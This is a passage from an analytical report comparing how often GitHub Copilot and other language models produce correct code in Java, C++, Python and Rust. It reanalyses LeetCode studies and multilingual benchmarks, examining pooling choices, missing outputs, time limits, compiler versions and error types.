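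Copilot's best results are weak evidence that it writes faster code than people do. LeetCode accepted about six Java suggestions for each problem that Copilot solved, and the fastest of these had an average percentile of about 86. The fastest of six human programs picked at random would have about the same average.

Ties can inflate the plain averages. On the one-bit character problem, a C++ program that took 0 milliseconds got a percentile of 100, one that took 3 got 84, and one that took 4 got 66. Many people's programs surely take 0 milliseconds too, so LeetCode seems to count a tie as a win. On another easy problem, 0 milliseconds got 100 and 3 milliseconds got 38, so most accepted programs took 3 milliseconds or less. If most of those took 0, the typical human program had a percentile of 100. The average for human programs can therefore be well above 50, so Copilot's averages don't show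 that it beat human programmers.

LeetCode's timings also vary from run to run. For *PerfArena*, a project that ranks models by the speed of their correct code, Rua, Mersha and colleagues (2026) submitted each program to LeetCode five times. The slowest time was typically 1.26 times the fastest, and in the worst case 8.5 times. Siroš and colleagues themselves warn that LeetCode's measurements may not be fully trustworthy. The percentiles also cover only accepted programs, so they leave out problems that a person solved but Copilot could not.

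### Counting the same submissions in six ways

Siroš and colleagues report a correctness rate of 75.66% for Java, which is the unweighted mean of the rates for the three difficulty levels (91.65%, 78.90% and 56.43%). The count they report beside it, 1,331 correct problems out of 1,735, gives 76.7%. Their overall rates for the other languages are also averaged across levels.

Several other rates can be calculated from the paper's counts. The paper gives the first row of this table and, apart from a rounding difference, the fourth. The other rows are new calculations from those counts.

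| Measure | Java | C++ | Python | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any suggestion, level-averaged | 75.66% | 73.33% | 66.92% | 62.23% |
| Any suggestion, pooled | 76.7% | 74.5% | 69.0% | 66.9% |
| Any suggestion, pooled, missing outputs count as failures | 76.5% | 74.2% | 50.5% | 57.5% |
| First suggestion, pooled | 59.9% | 58.0% | 55.5% | 45.1% |
| First suggestion, pooled, missing outputs count as failures | 59.8% | 57.7% | 40.6% | 38.8% |
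| Share of all suggestions accepted (first ten positions) | 52.3% | 54.3% | 55.2% | 47.9% |

Pooling results across difficulty levels favors Rust and Python most, because Copilot often produced nothing for hard problems in these languages. Hard problems make up 24% of the problems it answered in Java, but only 19% in Python and 17% in Rust.

Counting missing outputs as failures has a much larger effect. Python's any-suggestion rate drops from 69.0% to 50.5%, 7 points below Rust's. That gap is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. On first suggestions, Python still leads Rust by only 1.8 points, which is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

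Rust overtakes Python partly because Copilot offered more suggestions in Rust for most problems, which gave it more chances to produce a correct solution. On average, it offered between 5 and 6 suggestions per answered problem in Python, compared with about 9 for easy problems in Rust and 7 or 8 for medium ones. In Java, it offered about 9 or 10.

Python has the highest rate in the last row. LeetCode accepted 4,045 of 7,330 Python suggestions and 8,271 of 15,802 Java suggestions. Python's rate was lower than Java's on easy problems (61% against 74%), higher on medium ones (60% against 51%) and the same on hard ones (34%). In this measure, a problem with ten suggestions counts ten times as much as a problem with one, so Python's lead may simply mean that Copilot offered more suggestions for the medium problems it could solve than for the others.

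The right measure depends on what someone wants to know:

- **How often will the first suggestion solve my problem?** The first-suggestion rate with missing outputs as failures gives the answer. Java and C++ are close together at nearly 60%, and Python and Rust are both around 40%.
- **How often will I find a correct program if I test every suggestion?** This is the any-suggestion rate with missing outputs as failures, where Python comes last.
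- **Copilot has given me a program. How likely is it to be correct?** For a top-ranked program, the first-suggestion rate without missing outputs is the better guide. Python is then only 4.5 points behind Java.

Siroš and colleagues note that their first-suggestion rates are higher than those of Döderlein and colleagues and connect this with their larger dataset. Size alone does not raise the rate, but a smaller share of hard problems does. About a quarter of their problems were hard, compared with a third in the earlier study.

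Comparing the two studies requires giving each difficulty level in the later one equal weight and counting missing outputs as failures. With these adjustments, the later study's success rates for first suggestions are 59% for Java, 57% for C++ and 39% for Python, compared with 46%, 45% and 34% in the earlier study. Copilot may have improved between the studies, which would explain the remaining difference, or the 300 popular problems may have been harder than others at the same level.

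Missing outputs also distort the results by topic. Siroš and colleagues note that Java and C++ generally did best, except that Python led on recursion (functions that call themselves) and Rust led on game theory. Copilot solved 18 of 20 recursion problems in Python and 21 of 26 in Java. But it presumably faced about 26 in Python too and produced nothing for six of them. Counting those six as failures would lower Python's rate from 90% to about 70%, below Java's 81%. In the same way, Rust's 15 out of 17 on game theory would become 15 out of 20, below Java's 17 out of 20.

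### A larger test with the same gap

The largest of the four studies, *Assessing and Analyzing the Correctness of GitHub Copilot's Code Suggestions* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), tested Copilot on all 2,033 problems then on LeetCode. It reports correctness rates of 57.7% for Java, 54.1% for JavaScript, 41.0% for Python and 29.7% for C.

Copilot solved 70.0% of the problems in at least one language, 12.3 percentage points more than in Java alone. It solved 89.3% of easy problems, 72.1% of medium ones and 43.4% of hard ones. In C and Python, it did worst on graph problems, which involve networks of connected points. In Java and JavaScript, it did worst on problems about running totals and about heaps, which are data structures for quickly finding the smallest or largest item.

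JavaScript came last in Nguyen and Nadi's test, 30 points behind Java, but here it is less than 4 points behind. Copilot may have changed between the two studies, but 33 problems were also too few to establish the order. The gap between Java and Python is more consistent:

| Study | Problems | Java | Python | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Nadi | 33 | 57.6% | 42.4% | 15.2 |
| Döderlein and colleagues | 300 | 46.3% | 33.7% | 12.6 |
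| Siroš and colleagues, first suggestion, missing outputs as failures | 1,760 | 59.8% | 40.6% | 19.2 |
| Mo and colleagues | 2,033 | 57.7% | 41.0% | 16.7 |

### Why Copilot did worse in Python

Siroš and colleagues suggest two explanations for the Python results, both based on the training code. Python is popular with beginners, so GitHub may contain more poor code in Python than in Java or C++. Python also gives programmers more ways to write the same program, which may make it harder for a model to learn from examples. They say both ideas need further research. For Rust, they point to the small amount of public code, which can't explain the Python results because Python had plenty.

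They also point out that Copilot offered fewer suggestions in Python, so it had fewer chances to get one right. This lowers the share of problems with at least one correct suggestion, but it doesn't explain why the first suggestions were worse. On the easy problems that Copilot answered, LeetCode accepted 79.5% of first suggestions in Java and 69.8% in Python.

Missing outputs explain more of the gap between Python and Java. If Copilot had answered the 469 missing Python problems, and its first suggestions had been right as often as on other Python problems of the same difficulty level, it would have solved about 223 more. Its first-suggestion success rate would have been 53.4% instead of 40.6%, and the gap to Java would have been 6.4 percentage points instead of 19.2. By this estimate, missing outputs account for two thirds of the gap. The true share is probably lower, because the problems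 Copilot didn't answer were probably harder than the ones it did.

The missing suggestions may have been a fault of the product rather than the model. Copilot answered every easy problem in Java, but in Python it offered nothing for 72 easy problems, even after five tries. A model that can't solve a problem usually writes a wrong program, but it can also stop without writing anything, so the missing suggestions don't prove that the surrounding software was at fault.

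GitHub says Copilot can filter out suggestions that match public code if the customer turns this check on. Such a filter might block solutions to well-known LeetCode problems. Siroš and colleagues do not report whether the filter was on, but to explain the results, it would have had to block far more programs in Python than in Java. Copilot also hides duplicate suggestions, which can shorten a list but not empty it.

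Nguyen and Nadi found one problem where a rule about what Copilot should suggest affected the comparison between languages. The task was to find the longest path of increasing numbers in a grid. Copilot's Java, JavaScript and Python programs all used the same method and called a helper function named `dfs`, but only the Java program worked, because only it included the code for that function. Copilot's developers told Nguyen and Nadi that suggestions were not supposed to include helper functions, so the Java program was an exception to the rule.

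If the product were the only cause, the gap would disappear when researchers used the model directly. Döderlein and colleagues gave the same 300 problems to Codex, a model from the same family as the one in Copilot. They also tried removing the problem description, so that Codex saw little more than the function's name and inputs:

| | Java | C++ | C# | JavaScript | Python | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
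| Copilot | 46.3% | 45.3% | 44.3% | 37.3% | 33.7% | 18.7% |
| Codex | 39.3% | 41.3% | 33.7% | 32.3% | 30.3% | 18.3% |
| Codex without the description | 44.3% | 46.0% | 31.0% | 28.7% | 41.0% | 11.7% |

Codex's success rates put the languages in the same order as Copilot's, except that C++ was ahead of Java. Python was 9 points behind Java, so Copilot can't be the only cause of Python's low rate. But without the description, Codex did much better in Python, and the gap shrank to 3.3 points. Codex could evidently solve more of these problems in Python than the first test suggested. It probably recognised many of them by name, since its Python rate fell to 16.3% when Döderlein and colleagues kept the description but hid the function's name. Without the description, Copilot's Python rate rose only from 33.7% to 34.3%.

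The sampling temperature mattered even more than the description. The table gives Codex's rates at a temperature of 1. Lowering it to 0 raised the JavaScript rate from 32.3% to 70.3%, a bigger difference than between any two languages in the table.

The gap therefore most likely has more than one cause. In Siroš and colleagues' test, much of it came from Copilot not producing any Python program, and the product may well have caused that. The rest also appears in Codex, but it depends so much on the prompt that it is weak evidence that the model was worse at Python than at Java.

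### Copilot's current models and newer tests

Copilot's choice of models changes often. GitHub added Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026 (GitHub, 2026), and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17 (GitHub, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol now available*, 2026). It also offers Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the faster Gemini 4 Hydrogen, OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra, and MAI Code 2 Flash. On September 1, GitHub withdrew six older models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, from most of Copilot.

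The suggestions that appear while someone types come from a separate set of models. GitHub's July 2026 documentation does not name them, but it says they run on different companies' servers depending on the customer's plan. Anyone who repeated the LeetCode tests today would have to report the date, the model and the Copilot feature they used.

The newest comparisons of languages on LeetCode test models directly, without Copilot. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) compares Python and Java for two DeepSeek models and two small OpenAI models. These are its pass@1 results on medium problems:

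| | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 71.3% | 70.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.7% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 76.7% | 74.0% |
| o4-mini | 88.7% | 89.3% |

The paper describes Python as consistently better across nearly all models and levels. But the percentages are consistent with a set of 150 problems, so the differences amount to only one to four problems. On easy problems, the results for the two languages differ by at most two problems.

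In late 2026, Rua and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 99 LeetCode problems, 33 at each difficulty level. The models wrote programs in seven languages, including Java, C++ and Python but not Rust. Each model wrote one program per problem in each language, and LeetCode judged it. A response without a usable program counted as a failure.

The pass@1 rates ranged from 88.5% for GPT-5.4 mini to 99.7% for GPT-6 Astra, which failed 2 of its 693 attempts. Across all models, LeetCode's rejection rate was lowest for TypeScript programs (2.6%) and highest for C++ programs (4.2%), so the rates for Java and Python differed by at most 1.6 points. In 90% of cases, a model either solved a problem in all seven languages or failed it in all seven.

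If something about public Python code still made the language hard to learn, these models should also do worse in Python, and they do not. Their developers may have chosen the training code more carefully, or the models may be too good for these problems to reveal a difference. All 99 problems were public, so the models may also have seen solutions during training. Rua and colleagues found that models tended to do worse in less popular languages, which would fit the explanation for Rust, but with only seven languages the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

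The languages differed more on a second set of tasks, ten complete programs that do heavy computation, such as simulating planets' orbits. Pass@1 ranged from 31% to 100%, and the models got the same verdict in all seven languages 59% of the time, compared with 90% on LeetCode.

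## Benchmarks that set the same problems in many languages

The Copilot tests measured a whole product, so missing suggestions and lists of different lengths affected every comparison between languages. A controlled benchmark prompts the model directly and changes only the programming language, keeping the problems, the tests, the rest of the prompt and the number of attempts the same.

The difficult part of setting the same problems in many languages is testing the answers. Early benchmarks tested them with Python code, which a Java or Rust program can't run. Researchers have either translated that code into each language or replaced it with plain text that any program can read.

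### Translating Python tests

MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, includes the test `assert binomial_coeff(5, 2) == 10`. This line calls the model's function and stops with an error if the result is not 10. *MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022) translated the tests of MBPP and HumanEval into 18 other languages, including Java, C++ and Rust. Each language has its own compiler, usually about 200 lines long, which translates the function's name and arguments, the tests, the comment that describes the task and, where the language needs them, the types. The compiler doesn't have to translate solutions, because the model writes them. A separate tool adapts the vocabulary, so that a Python "list" becomes a C++ "vector".

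Translating a problem into another language can change it. One HumanEval task asks for the largest negative and the smallest positive integer in a list, with Python's `None` in place of a number that doesn't exist. For the list 2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7 the answer is `(None, 1)`. Rust has a type for values that may be absent, so the expected answer there becomes `(None, Some(1))`. The first line of the Rust function therefore shows that either number may be missing, while in the Python version this information appears only in the comment. Five HumanEval problems use types such as `Any`, which allows every kind of value, and Cassano and colleagues could not translate them into C++ or Rust.

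MultiPL-E tested Codex and two other models. Codex did as well or better in several other languages than in Python, although the problems were originally written for Python. It did especially well in JavaScript. Models generally scored higher in more popular languages, but some niche languages did as well as popular ones. Whether a language checks types before running the program made no consistent difference to scores.

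Athiwaratkun, Gouda and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models*, used a similar method to build MBXP, which covers Java and C++ but not Rust. Their converter infers types from the tests. If an argument is a whole number in one test and a decimal in another, the converter declares a type that allows both. It turns the one-line binomial test into a small Java program with a class, a comparison and an error message. A mistake in such a converter would lower the score in only one language, which would look like a weakness of the model.

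### Tests that any program can read

Contest judges don't need to translate tests between languages, because the programs they run read text and print text. A test for a program that computes binomial coefficients, for example, is the input "5 2" and the expected output "10" in every language. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier benchmarks that cover many languages. xCodeEval, from 2023, runs programs in many languages through one common system, but it takes all its problems from Codeforces and adds no new ones. McEval, from 2024, sets different tasks in each language. If a model solves 70% of McEval's Java tasks and 60% of its Rust tasks, the Java tasks may just be easier.

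Multi-LCB builds on LiveCodeBench, a Python-only benchmark that keeps adding new problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. Ivanova and colleagues set every LiveCodeBench problem in twelve languages. The AtCoder and Codeforces problems already used text input and output, but the LeetCode problems asked for a function, so a program converted their examples and hidden tests to text.

For example, the function in one LeetCode problem takes the list `enemyEnergies = [3, 2, 2]` and the number `currentEnergy = 2`. The converted input has "3 2 2" on the first line and "2" on the second. For a grid of numbers, the converter also adds a line with the number of rows.

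This format is easier to read in Python than in C++. A Python program reads one line and splits it at the spaces. The usual C++ instruction for reading a number skips line breaks, so the program can't tell where the list ends unless it first reads the whole line as text. Contest problems normally give the length of a list before its contents, so a model might mistake the first 3 for the length. With LeetCode's own C++ template, the model would not have had to write code to read the input.

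The prompt describes the model as an expert programmer in the chosen language and instructs it to write a complete program. Only the language's name changes. Each model generated ten programs per problem in each language at a temperature of 0.2, and pass@1 is the average over the ten runs. The limits for each test were six seconds and 4 GB of memory in every language.

The main results cover problems published between February and May 2025, chosen to be newer than the models' training data. Ivanova and colleagues report results for 24 open models, which anyone can download. They count each of OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models twice, once with low and once with medium reasoning effort.

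### Does Python lead?

These are the pass@1 rates, in percent, of the five models with the highest average over all twelve languages, followed by three other models. The last row was calculated for this report from the published table.

| Model | Python | C++ | Java | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 71.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 74.0 | 75.8 | 73.9 | 47.7 |
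| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 66.3 | 68.0 | 67.8 | 63.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 63.6 | 65.7 | 62.7 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 64.0 | 65.7 | 62.4 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.3 | 39.7 | 36.7 | 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 27.5 | 26.9 | 30.5 | 24.7 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4 | 44.2 | 40.8 | 2.8 |
| Mean of all 24 | 47.7 | 43.4 | 44.1 | 32.6 |

Python had the highest mean score of the twelve languages, but it was the best language for only 10 of the 24 models. The five strongest models all did better in C++ than in Python. Ivanova and colleagues' conclusion that Python consistently outperforms the other languages therefore doesn't hold for most models.

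Four models account for most of Python's mean lead over C++ and Java. Two are Nvidia's Nemotron models, including the one in the table. The other two are small Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger R1 model. All four have Python rates between 17 and 26 points above their C++ rates. Without them, Python's mean lead drops from 4.3 points to 1.1 over C++ and from 3.7 to 0.9 over Java, but it is still 9.4 points over Rust.

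C++'s small advantage among the strongest models is also uncertain. The paper gives GPT-OSS-120B's Python rate as 71.1 ± 2.1, but the 2.1 is only the spread between the ten runs and leaves out data noise, the effect of the choice of problems. The rates for ten attempts are all consistent with a set of 131 problems. For a set of that size and a rate of 70%, the standard formula gives a 95% interval of about 8 points either way for a single run. Averaging ten runs narrows the interval slightly, but it stays at 5 points or more either way because the model's success rate varies so much between problems. GPT-OSS-120B failed all ten times on 13% of them.

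A paired comparison of the two languages is more precise, but GPT-OSS-120B's 1.2-point lead in C++ amounts to only one and a half problems out of 131.

There is some evidence that the lead is more than noise between runs. Ivanova and colleagues repeated the whole test at temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0, and each of the five strongest models again did better in C++ both times. Chance would almost never put C++ ahead in all 15 comparisons (five models in three runs). These models seem slightly better in C++ on these problems, but a different set could reverse the order. Overall, strong models do about equally well in C++ and Python. On all 1,055 problems in the benchmark, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 86.6% in C++ and 85.6% in Python, while Qwen3-30B-Thinking scored 80.2% and 80.6%.

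Weaker models do better in Python than in C++, and the gap is larger on older problems. Across the fifteen models with results for both the newest problems and the full set, excluding the two Nemotron models, the mean lead in Python over C++ is 1.8 points on the newest problems and 4.5 points on the full set. The models may have seen more Python solutions to the older problems during training. The older problems are also easier, which can change the gap even without memorisation.

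### Is Rust harder, or do models get less practice in it?

GPT-OSS-120B does as well in Rust as in Python, so Rust's strict compiler doesn't prevent a model from solving these problems. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scores 3 points higher than GPT-OSS-120B in Python but 23 points lower in Rust. The compiler and tests were the same for both models, so the difference must come from the models, most likely from their training.

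Qwen3-235B-Thinking can solve most of the problems in Rust, but not reliably. With ten attempts per problem, it solved 82.4% at least once in Rust, compared with 87.0% in Python. Most of its Rust failures are on problems it can solve in Rust on another attempt. By contrast, ten attempts raised OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B's Rust rate only from 2.8% to 18.3%, while in Python it solved 84.0% of the problems at least once.

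Nemotron's results also show that a high solve rate in Python does not always mean a high rate in other languages. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which is about the same size, solves less than half as many problems as Nemotron in Python but almost nine times as many in Rust. Ivanova and colleagues say the Nemotron models were not explicitly trained in several languages.

Such a gap between languages can arise when developers train a model on contest problems in only some languages, rewarding it for programs that pass the tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training of this kind in only Python and C++. The model reliably solved about 10% of the training problems at the start and about 70% by the end. The report's description of the training does not show how much of this improvement carries over to Java or Rust.

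Athiwaratkun and colleagues tested the effect of training data more directly. They trained some models on 210 billion tokens of a single language (Python, Java or JavaScript) and others on all three languages, with 210 billion tokens of each. The largest models had 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training.

The Java-only models solved almost none of the Python exercises, but the Python-only models did well in Java. Athiwaratkun and colleagues suggest that files in one language often contain pieces of another. For example, a Python web project may include JavaScript in a string, while Java files seem to contain little Python. If so, the training data contains more Java than the number of Java files indicates. At the two largest sizes, the models trained on all three languages generally did better than the best single-language model, although in Python they only about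 equalled the Python-only model.

In another test, the prompt included a correct Python solution, and models had to write the same function in Java. The 13-billion-parameter Java-only model's pass@1 rose from 20% to 36%, even though it could hardly write Python. So some of its earlier failures came from not finding a method to solve the problem, which had little to do with Java. Two languages can therefore have similar pass rates because most failures happen before the model has to apply either language's rules.

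None of this rules out that Rust is harder to write. In Multi-LCB, GPT-OSS-120B did slightly better in Rust than in Python at the two higher temperatures, but no other model did better in Rust at any temperature. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *PROBE*, found Python ahead of Rust for every model on 1,651 older contest problems from the sites AIZU and AtCoder. They tested six models in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. These are the mean shares of tests passed, not of problems solved, for three of the models:

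| Model | Python | C++ | Java | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70% | 68% | 69% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 57% | 57% | 59% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 38% | 35% | 35% | 24% |

GPT-4.1 mini scores 3 points lower in Rust than in Python, while the much smaller Qwen model scores 14 points lower. Nogueira and colleagues think that Rust's smaller share of the training data makes it harder for small models to learn. Rust's strict rules would also affect small models more, because they make more mistakes and the Rust compiler rejects programs for mistakes that Python allows. Separating the two explanations would require training models on equal amounts of Rust and Python, as Athiwaratkun and colleagues did for Python, Java and JavaScript.

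### Same problems, different time limits

In PROBE, Python had the highest pass@1 for every model, while in Multi-LCB the strongest models did slightly better in C++. The two benchmarks use different models and problems, and they also set different time limits. Multi-LCB allows six seconds per test in all languages. PROBE sets a separate limit for each language and problem, at three times the longest run of the slowest known solution, so the limit for a Python program is based only on other Python programs.

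*Idea First, Code Later* (2026) reports results on 83 problems in the style of the ICPC university contests. Almost every model tested in both C++ and Python did better in C++. The paper attributes this to Python's slower speed, since Python programs with a correct algorithm often exceeded the time limit.

A harness can also leave out problems that Python is too slow for. The developers of the Beam model wrote reference solutions in Python and dropped a problem from the Python set if its solution took unusually long. They kept 70% of the problems for Python and all of them for C++. If a benchmark did the same, the rates it reported for Python and C++ would cover different sets of problems.

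If all languages share one time limit, the pass rates measure how often a user gets a program that is fast enough for a fixed deadline, whereas with separate limits they come closer to measuring how often the model finds a suitable algorithm and implements it correctly. A reader who sees only the rates can't tell which of the two they measure.

### Checking Multi-LCB's harness

Languages also change over time, so the compiler version can decide whether a program is accepted. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multilingual Code Intelligence*, point out that compiling and linking C++ or Rust can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's reasoning. Ivanova and colleagues give two lists of the versions they used, and the lists disagree:

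| Language | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 3.11 | 3.12.11 |
| C++ (GCC compiler) | 13 | 14.3.0 |
| Java (OpenJDK) | 21 | 8 |
| Rust | 1.79 | 1.88.0 |
| C# | .NET 8 | Mono 6.12 |

The difference in versions hardly matters for contest programs in Python and C++, but it could matter a lot for Java. Since version 10, Java has let programmers write `var` instead of naming a variable's type, and a Java 8 compiler rejects this. Rust added a built-in integer square root, `isqrt`, in version 1.84, so a correct program that uses it compiles with Rust 1.88 but not with 1.79. In both cases, the model would get a compile error for correctly using a newer feature.

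The scores offer some evidence about which list is right. GPT-OSS-120B scored between 66% and 72% in ten of the twelve languages, but only 57.3% in C# and 54.1% in Scala. GPT-OSS-20B also scored lowest in C# and Scala. According to the appendix, the harness used Mono for C#, an older system that lacks the priority queue Microsoft added in .NET 6, which many shortest-path programs need. The appendix also lists Scala 2.11.8, which dates from 2016. Old compilers would explain the low scores well, but Ivanova and colleagues attribute Scala's to features of the language and its small ecosystem. The strong models' rates in Java are close to their rates in Python and C++, so an old Java compiler, if the harness used one, can't have lowered those models' scores much.

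Another odd result is that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 28.8% in TypeScript but 6.3% in JavaScript. On the full set of problems, it scored 38.7% and 5.7%. TypeScript is JavaScript with types added, so a model that can solve a problem in TypeScript should usually be able to solve it in JavaScript too. The harness runs TypeScript with Deno and JavaScript with Node.js, and programs read their input differently in each. Perhaps the model's usual way of reading input in JavaScript fails under this harness. A systematic fault like this can produce a larger gap than any real difference in ability.

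To check their harness, Ivanova and colleagues compared their Python rates with 17 published LiveCodeBench results. The differences averaged between 3 and 4 points, which they consider normal variation. But 16 of their 17 rates were lower than the published ones, so their setup probably makes the test a little harder. Converting the LeetCode functions may be part of the reason. The check covers only Python, where reading the converted input is easiest, so it can't show whether the conversion lowers rates more in C++, Java or Rust.

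In two of the paper's three tables of pass@10, the column headed "Python" contains the average of the other twelve columns. The Python rates appear to come next, followed by the other eleven languages in alphabetical order. In the table for a temperature of 1.0, the column headed "Rust" lists 51.9% for OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, but the model's Rust rate appears to be 15.3%. The pass@10 rates quoted above come from the third table, in which the averages match the headings.

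The paper lists August 5, 2025 as the training cut-off for the GPT-OSS models, which is after the newest problems appeared. OpenAI released the models that day, so the true cut-off must be earlier, but readers can't confirm from the listed date that the problems were new to GPT-OSS.

These faults could explain why Qwen3-235B-Thinking is so far behind GPT-OSS-120B in Rust only if one of them affects one model's programs much more than the other's. This could happen, for example, if one model uses newer Rust features more often. Rust 1.88, the version listed in the appendix, would accept most of these features, but 1.79 would not. Publishing the rejected programs with the compiler's messages would settle the question.

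### What about current commercial models?

Multi-LCB includes no closed models, which are available only through a company's service. No published test appears to give the current Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models the same contest problems in Python, Java, C++ and Rust. The closest is the LeetCode comparison by Rua and colleagues, which left out Rust, where Multi-LCB found the largest gaps among the four languages.

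Some newer benchmarks do report Rust results for commercial models, but they ask the models to repair existing software projects. Each language has its own projects and its own faults, so these benchmarks have the same weakness as McEval. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) gives these shares of tasks solved for two models that their makers have since replaced:

| Model | Python | C and C++ | Java | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
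| GPT-5.5 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 86.0% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.0% | 71.4% | 86.0% | 88.4% |

Both models score highest on Rust, the reverse of its place in Multi-LCB. The percentages fit a set of 43 Rust tasks and 50 Python tasks, so GPT-5.5 left 3 Rust tasks and 11 Python tasks unsolved. The models may be better at repairing Rust programs, or the Rust tasks may be easier. The figures can't distinguish between these explanations because the tasks differ between the two languages.

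Other benchmarks of this type rank the languages differently again. In *SWE-Nexus* (2026), average success is highest in Java, at 37.1%, and lowest in JavaScript, at 12.7%. In *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026), where models write tests that reproduce a reported fault, Python is the only language with results above the overall average for every combination of model and method. Claude Opus 5, working in Claude Code, had the best overall result but succeeded on only 52.5% of the C++ tasks. *Multi-SWT-Bench* suggests that the particular C++ tasks used may partly explain the low C++ result.

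## Which errors occur in each language, and which a second attempt removes

A correctness rate shows how many programs failed but not why. The judge's verdicts give some information about the cause, but the same mistake can lead to different verdicts in different languages.

### One mistake in four languages

In an easy LeetCode problem, pupils stand in a line, and the program must count how many of them are out of place compared with a line sorted by height. For the heights 1, 3, 2, the sorted order is 1, 2, 3, so the answer is 2. The obvious method is to copy the list, sort the copy and count the positions where the two lists differ. This Rust function uses that method but does not compile:

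```rust
fn height_checker(heights: Vec<i32>) -> i32 {
    let mut expected = heights;
    expected.sort();
    let mut count = 0;
    for i in 0..heights.len() {
        if heights[i] != expected[i] {
            count += 1;
        }
    }
    count
}
```

The line `let mut expected = heights;` moves the list instead of copying it, so the compiler rejects `heights.len()` with error E0382, its code for using a value after a move. Changing the line to `let mut expected = heights.clone();` copies the list and makes the program correct.

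The equivalent line has a different effect in the other languages:

| Language | Line | Effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | `let mut expected = heights;` | moves the list | compile error |
| C++ | `vector<int> expected = heights;` | copies the list | accepted |
| Java | `int[] expected = heights;` | gives the same list a second name | wrong answer |
| Python | `expected = heights` | gives the same list a second name | wrong answer |

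In Java and Python, sorting `expected` also sorts `heights`, so the program always returns 0. The Rust program is no worse than these two and is easier to fix, because the compiler error gives the line number of the fault.

### Wrong answers or compile errors?

Ivanova and colleagues sorted the failures in Multi-LCB, their twelve-language benchmark, by type. Wrong answers were the largest group for every model, in Python and in the other languages. Compile errors were much more common in C++, Java, Rust and Go than in Python. Typical causes were missing imports, mismatched types and incorrect function signatures.

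Programs in Java, C# and Go also crashed more often than Python programs. Ivanova and colleagues link this to reading text input, so LeetCode's function format would probably prevent many of these crashes.

Compile errors can explain a gap between languages even when wrong answers are the most common failure. For example, a model might fail 32 of 100 problems in Python, 30 with wrong answers and 2 with crashes, and have the same 32 failures in Rust plus 15 compile errors. Wrong answers would still make up about two thirds of the Rust failures, but the whole gap between Python and Rust would come from compile errors. Ivanova and colleagues explain the lower scores in C++ and Rust this way.

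Their explanation of timeouts is less convincing. They found more timeouts in Java, Rust and Go and describe these as slower languages, but Rust and Go programs normally run much faster than Python programs. Their other explanation, that models sometimes write inefficient code, is more plausible.

*Beyond Pass Rate* (Arefin, 2026) found that compile errors were the most common failure. Arefin gave nine open models 2,707 free LeetCode problems in 12 languages, including Java, C++ and Python but not Rust, and submitted the programs to LeetCode. LeetCode accepted 38,761 of 325,343 jobs (12%), where a job is one problem given to one model in one language. Compile errors accounted for 63.25% of the failures, or more than half of all jobs.

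One reason is the models, all nine of which date from 2024 and have between 3 and 27 billion parameters. The best, Yi-Coder-9B-Chat, had a mean correctness of 23.64%, including partial credit for tests passed. Arefin found that compile errors made up a smaller share of the stronger models' failures.

But model strength can't fully explain the difference, because both studies tested Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, and its most common failure was a wrong answer in Multi-LCB and a compile error in Arefin's study. The harnesses must have contributed.

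Some compile errors may come from a missing function template. LeetCode's judge calls a function by name, such as `isOneBitCharacter`. If a model names its Java function `oneBitCharacter`, the judge's code refers to a function that doesn't exist and fails to compile. Arefin describes prompting for a LeetCode-compatible solution but does not mention giving the models the template. Multi-LCB requires complete programs, so the model has no function name to match.

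Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's results also suggest that many failures had little to do with the algorithm. Its mean correctness was 22.2%, but it solved 77.1% of the problems in at least one language. The two figures would be about the same if it had solved each problem in either every language or none.

### What Arefin's results can't be compared with

Arefin compares the models with a human acceptance rate of 57.2%. LeetCode calculates this rate from all submissions, including repeated ones. Someone who fails once and then succeeds has an acceptance rate of 50% on that problem, although their first-attempt rate is 0% and their eventual success rate is 100%. People also choose which problems to try and can run the examples before submitting. The human rate therefore doesn't measure how often a person would solve each of these problems in a single attempt.

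Comparisons with Python are also difficult because the final data include only 1,728 problems in Python, but at least 2,591 in every other language. Python's success rate would be too high if the missing problems were harder than average, and too low if they were easier. A fair comparison of Python and Java would use only the problems available in both.

The number of attempts is uncertain too. There were about 33,000 more jobs than the 292,356 possible combinations of nine models, 12 languages and 2,707 problems, so some combinations must have run more than once. Arefin also kept the best submission for each job when technical faults had led to several.

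### Separating the method from the code

A model can give a wrong answer because it didn't know how to solve the problem, or because it knew but made a mistake in the code. Wu, Chen and colleagues designed a benchmark called PseudoEval to separate these two causes (*Isolating Language-Coding from Problem-Solving*, 2025). They tested ten models in Python, C++ and Rust, once with only the problem statement and once with a solution in pseudocode, an informal outline of a program.

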